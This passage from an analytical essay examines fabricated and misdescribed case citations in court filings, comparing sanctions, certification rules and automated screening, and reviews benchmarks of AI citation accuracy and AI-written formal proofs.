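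Rodriguez also reports that Raymond Brescia, another law professor, expects sanctions to deter somewhat but thinks that preventing the worst harms may take rules that apply beforehand. Judge Kang, who issued a standing order on AI, defends it as a way to educate lawyers. He explains in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* that lawyers facing sanctions keep arguing that they did not know AI could produce false information, and an order that warns them takes away that excuse.

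Some lawyers miss or ignore the warning. The Southern District of Texas has a standing order that cautions filers to check AI output, and Bloomberg Government reports that a judge there sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the opponent had supplied. But one brief does not show how many other lawyers read the order and started checking.

Disclosure has the weakest record. Chief Justice Paul Crampton of Canada's Federal Court told Law360 Canada that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, but that very few declare it in their filings (*CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). Some who raise their hands may use AI only for work that never reaches a court.

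In *Hussein* (2025), a Canadian immigration case, the court could not find several authorities cited by the applicants' lawyer and repeatedly directed him to supply them. Only after the last direction did he say that he had used an AI research tool and had not verified its citations, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court*. A declaration of AI use is meant to prompt someone to look up the cases, but here the lawyer disclosed his AI use because the court had already looked for them.

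Some opponents of disclosure rules support certification. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that a New York court advisory committee with more than 40 members rejected bans and disclosure rules in favour of a certification implicit in the signature. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023) had already argued against judge-by-judge orders. Some orders were so vague that a lawyer could not tell whether polishing a brief with Grammarly counted as using AI, and the article warned that they might discourage the use of tools that help people without lawyers. It argued instead for public notices or court-wide rules adopted after public comment. Florida's rule avoids such vagueness because it applies whatever tools the filer used.

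The argument for software is that a program can look up thousands more citations with little extra work, while the work of human checking grows with the number of citations. Liu and colleagues draw on Cheng-chi Chang, who applies the Jevons paradox to law: when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If AI makes briefs cheaper to write, courts may receive more of them, and the number of citations to check can grow even while the fabrication rate falls. Screening at filing would also let courts enforce Rule 11 before an invented case enters the record, as National Law Review argued in June 2026.

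### A thousand filings

A small model can compare the size of these effects. Every input is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 1,000 |
| Citations in each | 20 |
| Chance that a citation is invented | 2%, independently of the others |
| Filers who check, and remove every invented case | 80% |
| Recall of a screening system | 90% |
| Sound citations that the system wrongly flags | 2% |

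If nobody checked, about 33% of the filings (1 − 0.98²⁰), or 332, would contain an invented case. With 80% of filers checking, 66 faulty filings remain. Sanctions and certification rules work by persuading more people to check. If one of them raised the share to 85%, 50 faulty filings would remain, and at 88%, 40 would. Nobody has measured either increase.

Suppose instead that the share stays at 80% and the court screens every filing. If the system catches nine in ten of the 66 faulty filings, about seven get through. (Applying the 90% to citations instead gives six filings with no correct flag at all, or eight with at least one missed invention.)

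The system would correctly flag about 72 invented citations and wrongly flag about 400 real ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. A third of all filings would get at least one wrong flag. Checking every flag, at three minutes each, would take about 24 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 20,000 citations.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the number of faulty filings left:

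| Assumption changed | No new remedy | 5 points more filers check | 8 points more filers check | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| 1.23% of citations invented (the best GPT-4o rate) | 44 | 33 | 26 | 4 |
| 6.57% invented (the GPT-5.1 rate) | 149 | 111 | 89 | 15 |
| Only half of filers check at first | 166 | 150 | 140 | 17 |
| Screening recall of 60% | 66 | 50 | 40 | 27 |
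| Staff follow up only a third of the flags | 66 | 50 | 40 | 47 |

Screening does best in every row except the last, where it does worse than raising the share of filers who check to 88%. The fabrication rate multiplies every column equally, so the ranking depends on the proportion of faulty filings each remedy removes. Raising the share who check from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of faulty filings, and raising it to 88% removes 40%. The proportion removed by screening is its recall multiplied by the share of flags that somebody follows up. To match screening with 90% recall and full follow-up, a sanction or rule would have to get 98% of filers to check.

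The estimate of 400 wrong flags is much less certain, because it depends on the false-alarm rate and hardly at all on how many citations are false. If the system flagged every case missing from a database that lacked 10% of real decisions, it would raise about 2,000 wrong flags, or two per filing. Staff might then stop reading the flags, which would lead to the result in the last row. A court choosing a system should therefore care at least as much about false alarms as about the last few percentage points of recall.

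If fabrications cluster in a few briefs, fewer filings are faulty, and screening looks even better. The system has ten chances to detect a fabrication in a brief with ten invented cases.

### Combining remedies

The model assumes that the share of filers who check stays at 80% when screening begins, but screening would probably change their behavior. For the earlier lawyer, whose hour of checking costs $300 and whose brief has a 33% chance of containing an invented case, checking pays if *d* × *S* exceeds about $900. If one invented case in ten comes to light, the loss has to be above $9,000. If screening exposes nine in ten, a loss of just over $1,000 is enough, which is half the median total fine in Rodriguez's tables. Screening would therefore let courts deter this lawyer without the heavy penalties of 2026.

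The amount could be lower still for someone without a lawyer. A person who values an hour at $20 would need to face a loss of only about $67, though looking up cases without a subscription may take longer than an hour. A court could let everyone correct wrong digits and supply missing copies for free, and charge a small fixed sum only for cases that do not exist.

Screening could make filers less careful if the court returns faulty briefs for correction without charging for them, because a busy lawyer may decide to rely on the court's check. In the extreme case where all 1,000 filers stop checking, there would be 332 faulty filings instead of 66, and screening would miss 33 of them. That is still fewer than the 40 left when 88% of filers check and nobody screens, but at 85% recall, screening would miss 50.

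Certification makes fault easier to prove, so a penalty is more likely once screening has exposed an invented case. Florida put certification and sanctions in one rule. According to National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026), the amended rule expressly lets judges punish a false certification with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* tries to assign responsibility when several people work on a brief by requiring a signature from everyone who helped draft it. If they used AI, each must certify that the citations refer to real authorities and that the filer "or another human" reviewed the AI's text. Under that wording, each signer can still assume that one of the others did the review. Naming the person who looked up the cases would prevent this.

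Combining disclosure with sanctions achieves less. Crampton has warned that his court will not hesitate to impose costs on lawyers who fail to declare their use of AI. But the court usually learns of undeclared use when it cannot find a cited case, as in *Hussein*, so the sanction mostly adds to the penalty for filers already caught through their citations. Lawyers who use AI and check the results carefully run little risk if they don't declare it.

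### Evidence that the remedies work

None of these remedies has a measured effect on the number of invented cases that filers submit. The available evidence on sanctions shows penalties and cases rising together. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Charlotin said both were still increasing and mentioned a single day with ten cases from ten courts. Sanctions have therefore not solved the problem, though they may have slowed it. The evidence on software is better, but it comes from tests of how many planted errors a program finds, not from use in court.

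Courts adopted their rules at different times, so researchers could compare the change in fabricated citations in courts that adopted a rule with the change over the same period in courts that had not. No one appears to have published such a study.

The closest comparison comes from psychology journals. Statcheck is a program that recalculates *p* values, the figures researchers use to judge whether a result could be due to chance. Articles usually report the other numbers the calculation needs, so the check takes little effort, like looking up a case. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that began using the program during peer review with two similar journals that did not, before and after the change. Across more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics, inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used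 it, as did the more serious errors that affect whether a result counts as statistically significant.

This is encouraging for screening, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which left less room to pick a flattering analysis. But they call the support preliminary. The journals chose whether to use the program, and editors who adopt one may also be tightening other standards. Journals can also hold back an article until its authors correct it, while a court often has to accept a brief by a deadline.

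Published rulings would be a poor measure for a similar study of courts, because a judge who adopts a rule on invented cases probably starts looking for them. Researchers would instead need random audits, like those described earlier, of filings from before and after each court's change.

Studies of these orders' effects would also need to separate different kinds of order. Even the early ones varied a great deal. In June 2023, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required filers to disclose any use of AI and certify that every citation was accurate. Judge Stephen Vaden's order at the Court of International Trade addressed confidential business information and did not mention checking citations. Averaging the effects of the 300 or so orders would mix remedies that have little in common. Ropes & Gray's tracker lists the dates and scope of many of them.

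Two other factors could distort the comparison. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that the share brought by self-represented litigants, excluding prisoners, rose from a long-standing 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. A court could therefore receive more fabricated citations because its mix of filers had changed, so researchers should compare lawyers with lawyers and self-represented litigants with one another. Courts may also adopt a rule just after an unusually bad month, when fabricated citations would probably fall the next month even without the rule.

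Comparing Florida's circuits before and after the statewide rule, as suggested earlier, would be a sharper test than most. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* describes how the state's two largest circuits, including the one that covers Miami-Dade County, had required lawyers to certify whether they had used AI. The statewide rule replaced that requirement with a new one in those circuits and introduced a requirement in circuits that had no order. If the old and new requirements work equally well, only the circuits that had no order should improve. If only the new one works, both groups should improve by about the same proportion. Because the rule took effect across the state at once, estimating what would have happened without it would require a comparison with courts in another state. More before-and-after comparisons may become possible, since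 Demir notes that the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify authorities and that Texas has proposed a rule under which signers vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings.

Such an audit would have to be large to detect a small effect. Using the model's figures, suppose a rule raises the share of filers who check from 80% to 85%, so that faulty filings fall from 6.6% to 5.0% of the total. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,600 filings in each of four groups (courts with and without the rule, before and after it took effect). At an hour per filing, checking them by hand would take more than 26,000 hours. Detecting an effect as large as the one assumed for screening would take only about 420 filings per group, or about 1,700 hours. Real samples would have to be larger, because they would include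 filings written without AI and several from the same lawyer. Software could look up the citations first, leaving people to check only the cases it couldn't find.

A court system introducing screening could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random which courts start first. Randomly choosing individual filings within one court would be simpler, and would show how many invented cases the system stops. But lawyers would not know in advance which briefs the court would screen, so this design could not show whether they check more when they know that invented cases will be caught. Measuring that would require announcing each court's start date and auditing the briefs as first submitted, before the system prompted any corrections.

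## Real cases cited for things they do not say

An audit that only checked whether citations exist would pass a brief that cited real cases, even if none of them supported its argument. Verma describes a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a well-known 2003 decision on electronic evidence, with the correct name, volume and page. The filing presented two sentences about a lawyer's duty to supervise as quotations from the opinion, but they do not appear in it.

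### Five claims in one citation

A filer who cites a case in support of a point claims that the case exists, that it contains any words quoted from it, that it supports the point, and that no later decision has undone it. With the argument as a whole, the filer also implies that they have not left out a decision going the other way. American lawyers have to tell the court about controlling decisions directly against their position if the other side has not.

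These claims take very different amounts of work to check. The times here are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Claim | How to check it | Rough time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the volume and page | 3 minutes | Anyone with a full database |
| The quotation is exact | Search the opinion for the words | 3 minutes | Anyone with the opinion |
| The case supports the point | Read the relevant part of the opinion, sometimes all of it | 15 minutes to an hour | Someone with legal training |
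| The case is still good law | Run a citator and read the later decisions it marks as negative | 10 minutes or more | Someone with legal training and usually a subscription |
| No contrary authority is missing | Research the question again | Several hours per question | A lawyer who knows the field |

For a hypothetical brief with 20 citations, ten quotations and three disputed legal questions, looking up the cases to confirm they exist would take an hour, and searching for the quotations would take half an hour. Reading the cases would take five hours and 20 minutes at 16 minutes each, the figure from the earlier ten-hour example. Checking their later history would take another three hours and 20 minutes, and fresh research on the three questions might take nine hours. The total is about 19 hours, or $5,750 at $300 an hour, and confirming that the cases exist takes about 5% of that time.

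The last check is never really finished, because a search that finds no contrary decision may have used the wrong words or missed a court that describes the same problem differently. Hicks adds an error that no search can find, in which a lawyer's argument concedes something the client did not need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch that error.

Filers therefore have little incentive to do the more expensive checks. Suppose a brief has an even chance of misdescribing a case if the filer hasn't read the cases it cites, and someone notices one such error in ten. Reading the 20 cases costs $1,600, so it is worth the money only if the filer would lose more than $32,000 if caught. At the same odds, looking the cases up would be worth it if the filer would lose more than $6,000. The real gap is probably wider, because an opponent or judge also has to read an opinion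 to notice that a brief misdescribes it.

### How common the costlier errors are

By October 2026, 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support, according to Demir. The share among all briefs is unknown.

A letter from the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) in *An v. Archblock* illustrates what finding these citations involves. The judge checked the cases cited in a motion one by one. The filer had cited one decision for a point about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but it concerned a motion to dismiss and did not involve discovery. The filer had also attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. *Deutsch* is about a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the sentence in any decision from Delaware or elsewhere.

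Tools sold to lawyers make these errors too. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research products that search a legal database before they answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or relied on a source that did not support it. Demir reports that the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although their makers had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. In the group's previous study, general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of queries, according to Stanford HAI.

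A tool that searches a database before answering can still find a case on the right topic and describe it wrongly. If a tool errs 17% of the time and its errors are independent, a lawyer who relies on five answers has a 61% chance of getting at least one bad one. At a 33% error rate, the chance is 86%. Magesh and colleagues included some questions with false premises, so error rates might be lower in ordinary research, and the products have changed since. But the problem persists. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, a federal court in New York dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

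The most relevant newer test comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Harvey had AI models write briefs, using case law from CourtListener and federal court records. According to Hicks's summary of the results, even the strongest models sometimes made needless concessions, dropped strong arguments that had appeared in earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The cited cases are real, and all of these errors can pass for ordinary legal writing.

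Harvey has also published a broader benchmark of legal tasks, in which a model passes a task only if it gets every required fact, conclusion, citation and analytical step right. In the company's first results, the best model passed 7.1% of the tasks. By 19 November 2026, the best score on a version run by Vals AI (2026), an independent testing company, was about 27%. The two versions may differ in difficulty, so some of the increase may not reflect progress.

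These scores are not as bad as they look. If each task had 30 requirements and a model met each one independently, a model that passed 7.1% of tasks would be meeting about 92% of the requirements, and one that passed 27% would be meeting about 96%. But a supervising lawyer would still have to find the one or two failures among the 30 requirements in each task.

AI checkers are weaker on these errors as well. GPT-5 found every non-existent case in the test by Liu and colleagues but only 83% of the misrepresented ones. Verma studied why models accept citations to the wrong page. In one example, a court had cited page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino for the principle that statements must be read in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which discusses competition among casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a sentence about context, which does not appear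 on page 371.

In roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" said something it did not say. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have been falsely reassured. Verma then told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. With these instructions, the models flagged more citations in general. In court opinions, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but every model also flagged more of the correct citations, by as much as 24.5 points.

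### When none of the answers is right

Some cases are misdescribed because a model uses the closest authority it can find when the right one is missing. Demir tested for this with 5,314 multiple-choice questions, removing the correct holding from 1,670 of them. The six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions.

Demir also tested four *decision models*, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Of these, Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, chose a wrong holding least often. It did so in 30.1% of the altered questions, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models.

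Jev needlessly declined to pick a holding far more often than Gemini, and it named only slightly fewer wrong holdings overall. When the right holding was on the list, Jev answered "none of these" 26.2% of the time, while Gemini did so 4.2% of the time. Jev also picked a wrong holding somewhat more often than Gemini in these questions. The published percentages imply that across all 5,314 questions, Jev named a wrong holding about 18.1% of the time and Gemini about 18.7%. Jev cost about a nineteenth as much to run as Gemini.

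Using two models together worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, chose the same option, and sent the remaining questions to a person. On the questions he had set aside for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while needless reviews (questions sent to a person even though the right holding was listed) rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about 1.1 more needless reviews for each wrong citation avoided. Most lawyers should accept that tradeoff, since a review takes only some reading and a wrong citation can lead to a sanction. The full workload is somewhat larger, because a person also has to review the flagged questions for which no listed holding was right.

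The test has limits as evidence about briefs. The models saw a short passage and a list of holdings but not the cited opinion, so they had to infer the holding from context and could not check whether the opinion supported the claim. Demir also removed the right holding from 31% of the questions, and nobody knows how often the right authority is missing in practice. If it is rarely missing, caution like Jev's produces many needless reviews for each error it prevents.

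### Deleting the quotation marks

An error can become harder to find and still be just as false, as a Delaware lawyer showed in January 2026 while representing the plaintiffs in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. On 27 January the defendants told the court that his brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day he admitted that he had revised the text with a generative AI tool and had not verified the citations. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief.

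Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote in an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), that in the correction the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that fiduciaries (people such as directors, who must act in a company's interest) almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the company's. *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

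When the defendants objected again, the lawyer complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. He insisted that the authorities "are real" and support his arguments. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations to a court. She ordered him to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the propositions, and to say whether he had read the opinions before filing the correction.

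Anyone can check a quotation by searching the opinion for the words. Without the quotation marks, the same sentence is a paraphrase, and someone has to read the opinion to find out that it is wrong. The lawyer may not have meant to make the error harder to find, since deleting the marks was the quickest way to deal with the complaint that the quotations did not exist.

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. The court spared the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor whose filing contained fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, and who then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

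### Whether errors are moving out of sight

If courts and software catch more invented cases, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that can be found only by reading the cited case. Invented cases might disappear while misdescribed ones stay as common as before, or filers might replace invented cases with real ones that do not support the point. Only the second outcome would be displacement, meaning that policing one error produces more of another.

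The mix of errors hardly shows whether filers delete the invented cases that a citation checker catches or replace them with real cases that do not fit. Suppose 1,000 briefs contain 100 invented cases and 70 misdescribed ones, and a checker catches 90 of the invented cases. If the filers delete all 90, misdescribed cases rise from 41% of the errors to 88%, though there are still only 70 of them. If the filers replace 30 of the 90 with real cases that do not fit and delete the rest, the share is 91%, but the number of misdescribed cases has grown to 100. A study would therefore have to count misdescribed cases per brief, not as a share of all errors.

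Charlotin labels the kind of error in each entry, but no one has published a count of his labels by year. Of the fifty consecutive entries from 13 to 26 January 2026, fourteen (28%) involved misrepresented case law. By October, 42% of entries in the whole database involved misrepresented authority. The share may have grown, but two weeks of entries is a small sample, and the October count may include misdescribed exhibits, which appeared in another two of the fifty. Better labelling by Charlotin or closer reading by judges would also raise the percentage, even if what people file had not changed.

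The same fifty entries suggest a more serious problem with the data. In all fourteen that recorded a misdescribed case, the court had also found an invented case or a false quotation. Perhaps careless filers usually make several kinds of error together. But courts may also read the real cases closely only after an error that is easier to spot has made them suspicious. If so, a brief with no invented cases would get much less scrutiny, and reducing fabricated citations would also reduce the number of misdescribed cases on record, even if filers misdescribed as many as before.

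These errors are easy to miss when reading. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held in February 2026 that five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority had all violated Rule 11. One of them, the local lawyer, had read the whole draft, and none of its quotations or citations had stood out to him.

Checks for invented cases will probably shift some errors to real cases cited for things they do not say. When software reports a missing case, a hurried filer has a reason to find a real one on a similar subject, and a drafting tool connected to a case database can make that substitution itself. The Fifth Circuit remarked in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements, which fits such a shift and a simple decline in invented cases equally well. In *Leiske*, a correction made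 an error harder to see, but one instance does not establish a trend. Legally trained readers could settle the matter by reading a sample of the cases cited in randomly chosen briefs. At 16 minutes a case, reading two cases from each of 1,000 briefs would take about 530 hours.

### Judging whether the authority warrants the claim

If the costlier errors matter at least as much as invented cases, then a test that asks only whether citations are real measures the wrong thing. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge legal AI by *legal warrant*, meaning whether the authority it offers entitles it to make the claim. They define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the place, the date, the court and the stage of the case. The authority must satisfy five conditions:

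1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in that context.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the status that the system gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not appear as binding law.

In the main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks an AI system whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The system could answer yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which is real and does set a 30-day limit. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass a check that the citation exists and a check that it is on topic. Someone who believed it might give up on day 31 with about a month left to appeal.

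Taranukhin and Shwartz propose breaking each answer into the claims that might change what a user does, and labelling how well the cited authority supports each one. They would also score whether the system should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for a missing fact or declined. A system that refused every question would score badly, because it would withhold information that the law supports. To try out the labels, they wrote three answers to each of six questions and extracted 42 pairs of claims and authorities. The labels can separate real but inapplicable sources from good ones. The results do not measure how often actual systems go wrong, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers themselves and chose cases where the usual tests would fail.

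The argument is persuasive as an account of what lawyers need, and it exposes a weakness in tests that count only invented cases. Its main difficulty is the expense of having a legally trained reviewer audit the claims. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that a language model used as a judge tends to make the same mistakes as the systems it judges, so an expert has to confirm its labels for high-risk claims.

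Experts also disagree. Verma had three legal analysts with litigation experience decide whether citations were on point. All three gave the same answer for nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. The agreement on briefs is less reassuring than it sounds, because the published agreement statistics imply that 28 of the 30 answers were the same, either all "yes" or all "no", and people agree easily when nearly every item has the same answer. The analysts were also judging citations that were either genuine or deliberately altered, which should be easier than judging a lawyer's hopeful reading of an ambiguous opinion.

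Courts exist to resolve some of this disagreement. Two sides often cite the same case for opposite conclusions, and a lawyer may properly ask a judge to extend a ruling to facts it did not cover. Taranukhin and Shwartz allow for this with labels such as "partial", "inferential" and "unsettled". In their view, a good-faith argument can be warranted even if it loses, as long as the filer states the present law accurately, discloses contrary authority and presents the extension as an argument. Under that rule, the use of *Perconti* in Delaware would be unwarranted, because the idea it was cited for was not in the case at all. The rule is less helpful when a case only partly supports a point.

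A judge can sanction someone for citing a nonexistent case without deciding any legal dispute. When the case is real, the line between misdescribing it and making a legitimate argument about it is less certain, and courts could often draw it wrongly. Suppose two careful lawyers would disagree about one citation in ten, and one citation in 20 truly misrepresents its case. A brief with 20 citations would then contain, on average, two disputed citations and one misrepresentation. A court that treated every disputed citation as misconduct would punish legitimate arguments at least as often as false ones.

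## Making a costly claim cheaper to check

Much of the time it takes to check whether a source supports a claim is spent finding the right passage. If the lawyer in *Leiske* had been required to copy the sentence in *Perconti* that he relied on, with its page number, he would have discovered that there was no such sentence. Whoever makes a claim should know where its support is, so it is reasonable to ask them for something that others can check quickly.

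AI developers have tried three main versions of this:

| What comes with the claim | What a quick check can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An exact quotation and a link to its source | Whether the source exists and contains the words | Whether the words, read in context, support the claim |
| A formal proof | Whether every step follows from the rules | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
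| A solution written so that a weaker model can check it | Whether the weaker model accepts it | Whether the weaker model is mistaken |

### Quotations and links

An AI research tool can attach a link to each statement and quote the words the statement relies on. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, which gives developers references to the exact characters in a source document. Ordinary software can then search the source for the quoted words, as a citation checker does with quotations from court opinions. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the statement, but that might take two minutes instead of the 16 assumed earlier for reading a case.

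An accurate quotation can still mislead. In Taranukhin and Shwartz's example of the appeal deadline, a tool could quote the 30-day limit word for word, and a reader who looked only at the highlighted sentence would miss the exception in the next paragraph. A quotation also doesn't show whether the tool ignored a better source.

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured how often the sources support the statements. They gave 14 models web search and research questions from a set of 130, and asked for reports with links. A program tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the statement and whether it supported the facts in it. The results for five of the models were:

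| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will almost always find a real page on the right subject, but with most of these models, at least four times in ten the page does not support the statement it is cited for.

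The support figures may be too low. The researchers applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without its own link, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much higher figures from a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the gap does not show that the tools got worse, and all of these models now have successors. Even at 94%, a report with 50 cited statements would contain about three that its sources did not support.

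More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though at least 92% of links opened and led to a page on the right topic. Some samples were small (one set of percentages is consistent with as few as 39 citations), so the figures are rough, but the share fell for both models.

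Unsupported statements are often partly right. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI's tool credited a training method to an author named Kulkarni. The cited paper does describe the method, but Kulkarni did not write the paper. Kulkarni had published on the same subject, so even someone who knew the field might have missed the error.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof leaves less for the reader to check. The author writes both the claim and its proof in a language with exact rules. A small program called a *kernel* checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because invented steps do no harm. The kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

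Unlike a citation checker, a proof assistant's kernel doesn't depend on a database that may have gaps. But if a model fails to find a proof, the claim may still be true.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied formal verification to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks.

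The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it. The researchers turned each test into a formal statement that the program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them, while a proof covers them all. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for a kernel called Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

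The guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, not every function. It assumes a program that runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET notes that the guarantee excludes problems caused by threads, by code that the program loads while running and by faulty hardware. The proof would also still succeed if a library gave a wrong answer without crashing, unless the original fuzz test checked the answer.

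Existing tests were a sensible starting point because people had written them and their meaning was fairly clear. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a similar method for translating programs between two proof languages. Software derives the formal statement from the original source code, so nobody has to write a new one for each program. In both methods, any mistake in the original carries over to the proof. For example, if a fuzz test leaves out an important function, the proof won't cover it.

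### Proving the wrong thing

The amount a person has to confirm varies widely. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A mathematician can confirm in minutes that the formal version matches this statement.

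Claims about software can rarely be stated so briefly. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long. They rest on about 26,000 lines that state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves, and people have to trust those lines. At a hypothetical 100 lines an hour, reading the trusted lines would take 260 hours and reading the proofs would take 65,000. The kernel checks the proofs, which saves people more than 99% of the reading, but the rest would still take more than six weeks of full-time work.

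A proof can be nearly useless if the statement it proves is weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the formal statement requires only that the result is not negative, the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Statements can also be missing altogether. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no *postcondition*, the part that specifies what must be true of the result. The verifier had confirmed that these programs would finish running and follow Dafny's rules, but not that they gave the right answer.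 Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. A few of the others stated a condition of their own, but someone who saw only the 99.1% figure would badly overestimate what had been proved.

The researchers' own system requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though faulty tests or translation errors could also cause these failures.

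A specification can also be too narrow. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote a condition that required a number *k* to be smaller than the count of distinct items in a list, although *k* could also equal that count. A proof based on that condition would not cover the valid inputs where the two are equal.

Testing can expose some of these faults. One method, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on answers known to be right or wrong. A good postcondition accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones, so "not negative" would fail because it accepts 0, a wrong answer for the list above. Anthropic's project also tested a program that runs a subset of Python. Claude proved that the program matched a formal description of Python, and the researchers then compared it with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. Their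 results matched 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known special cases.

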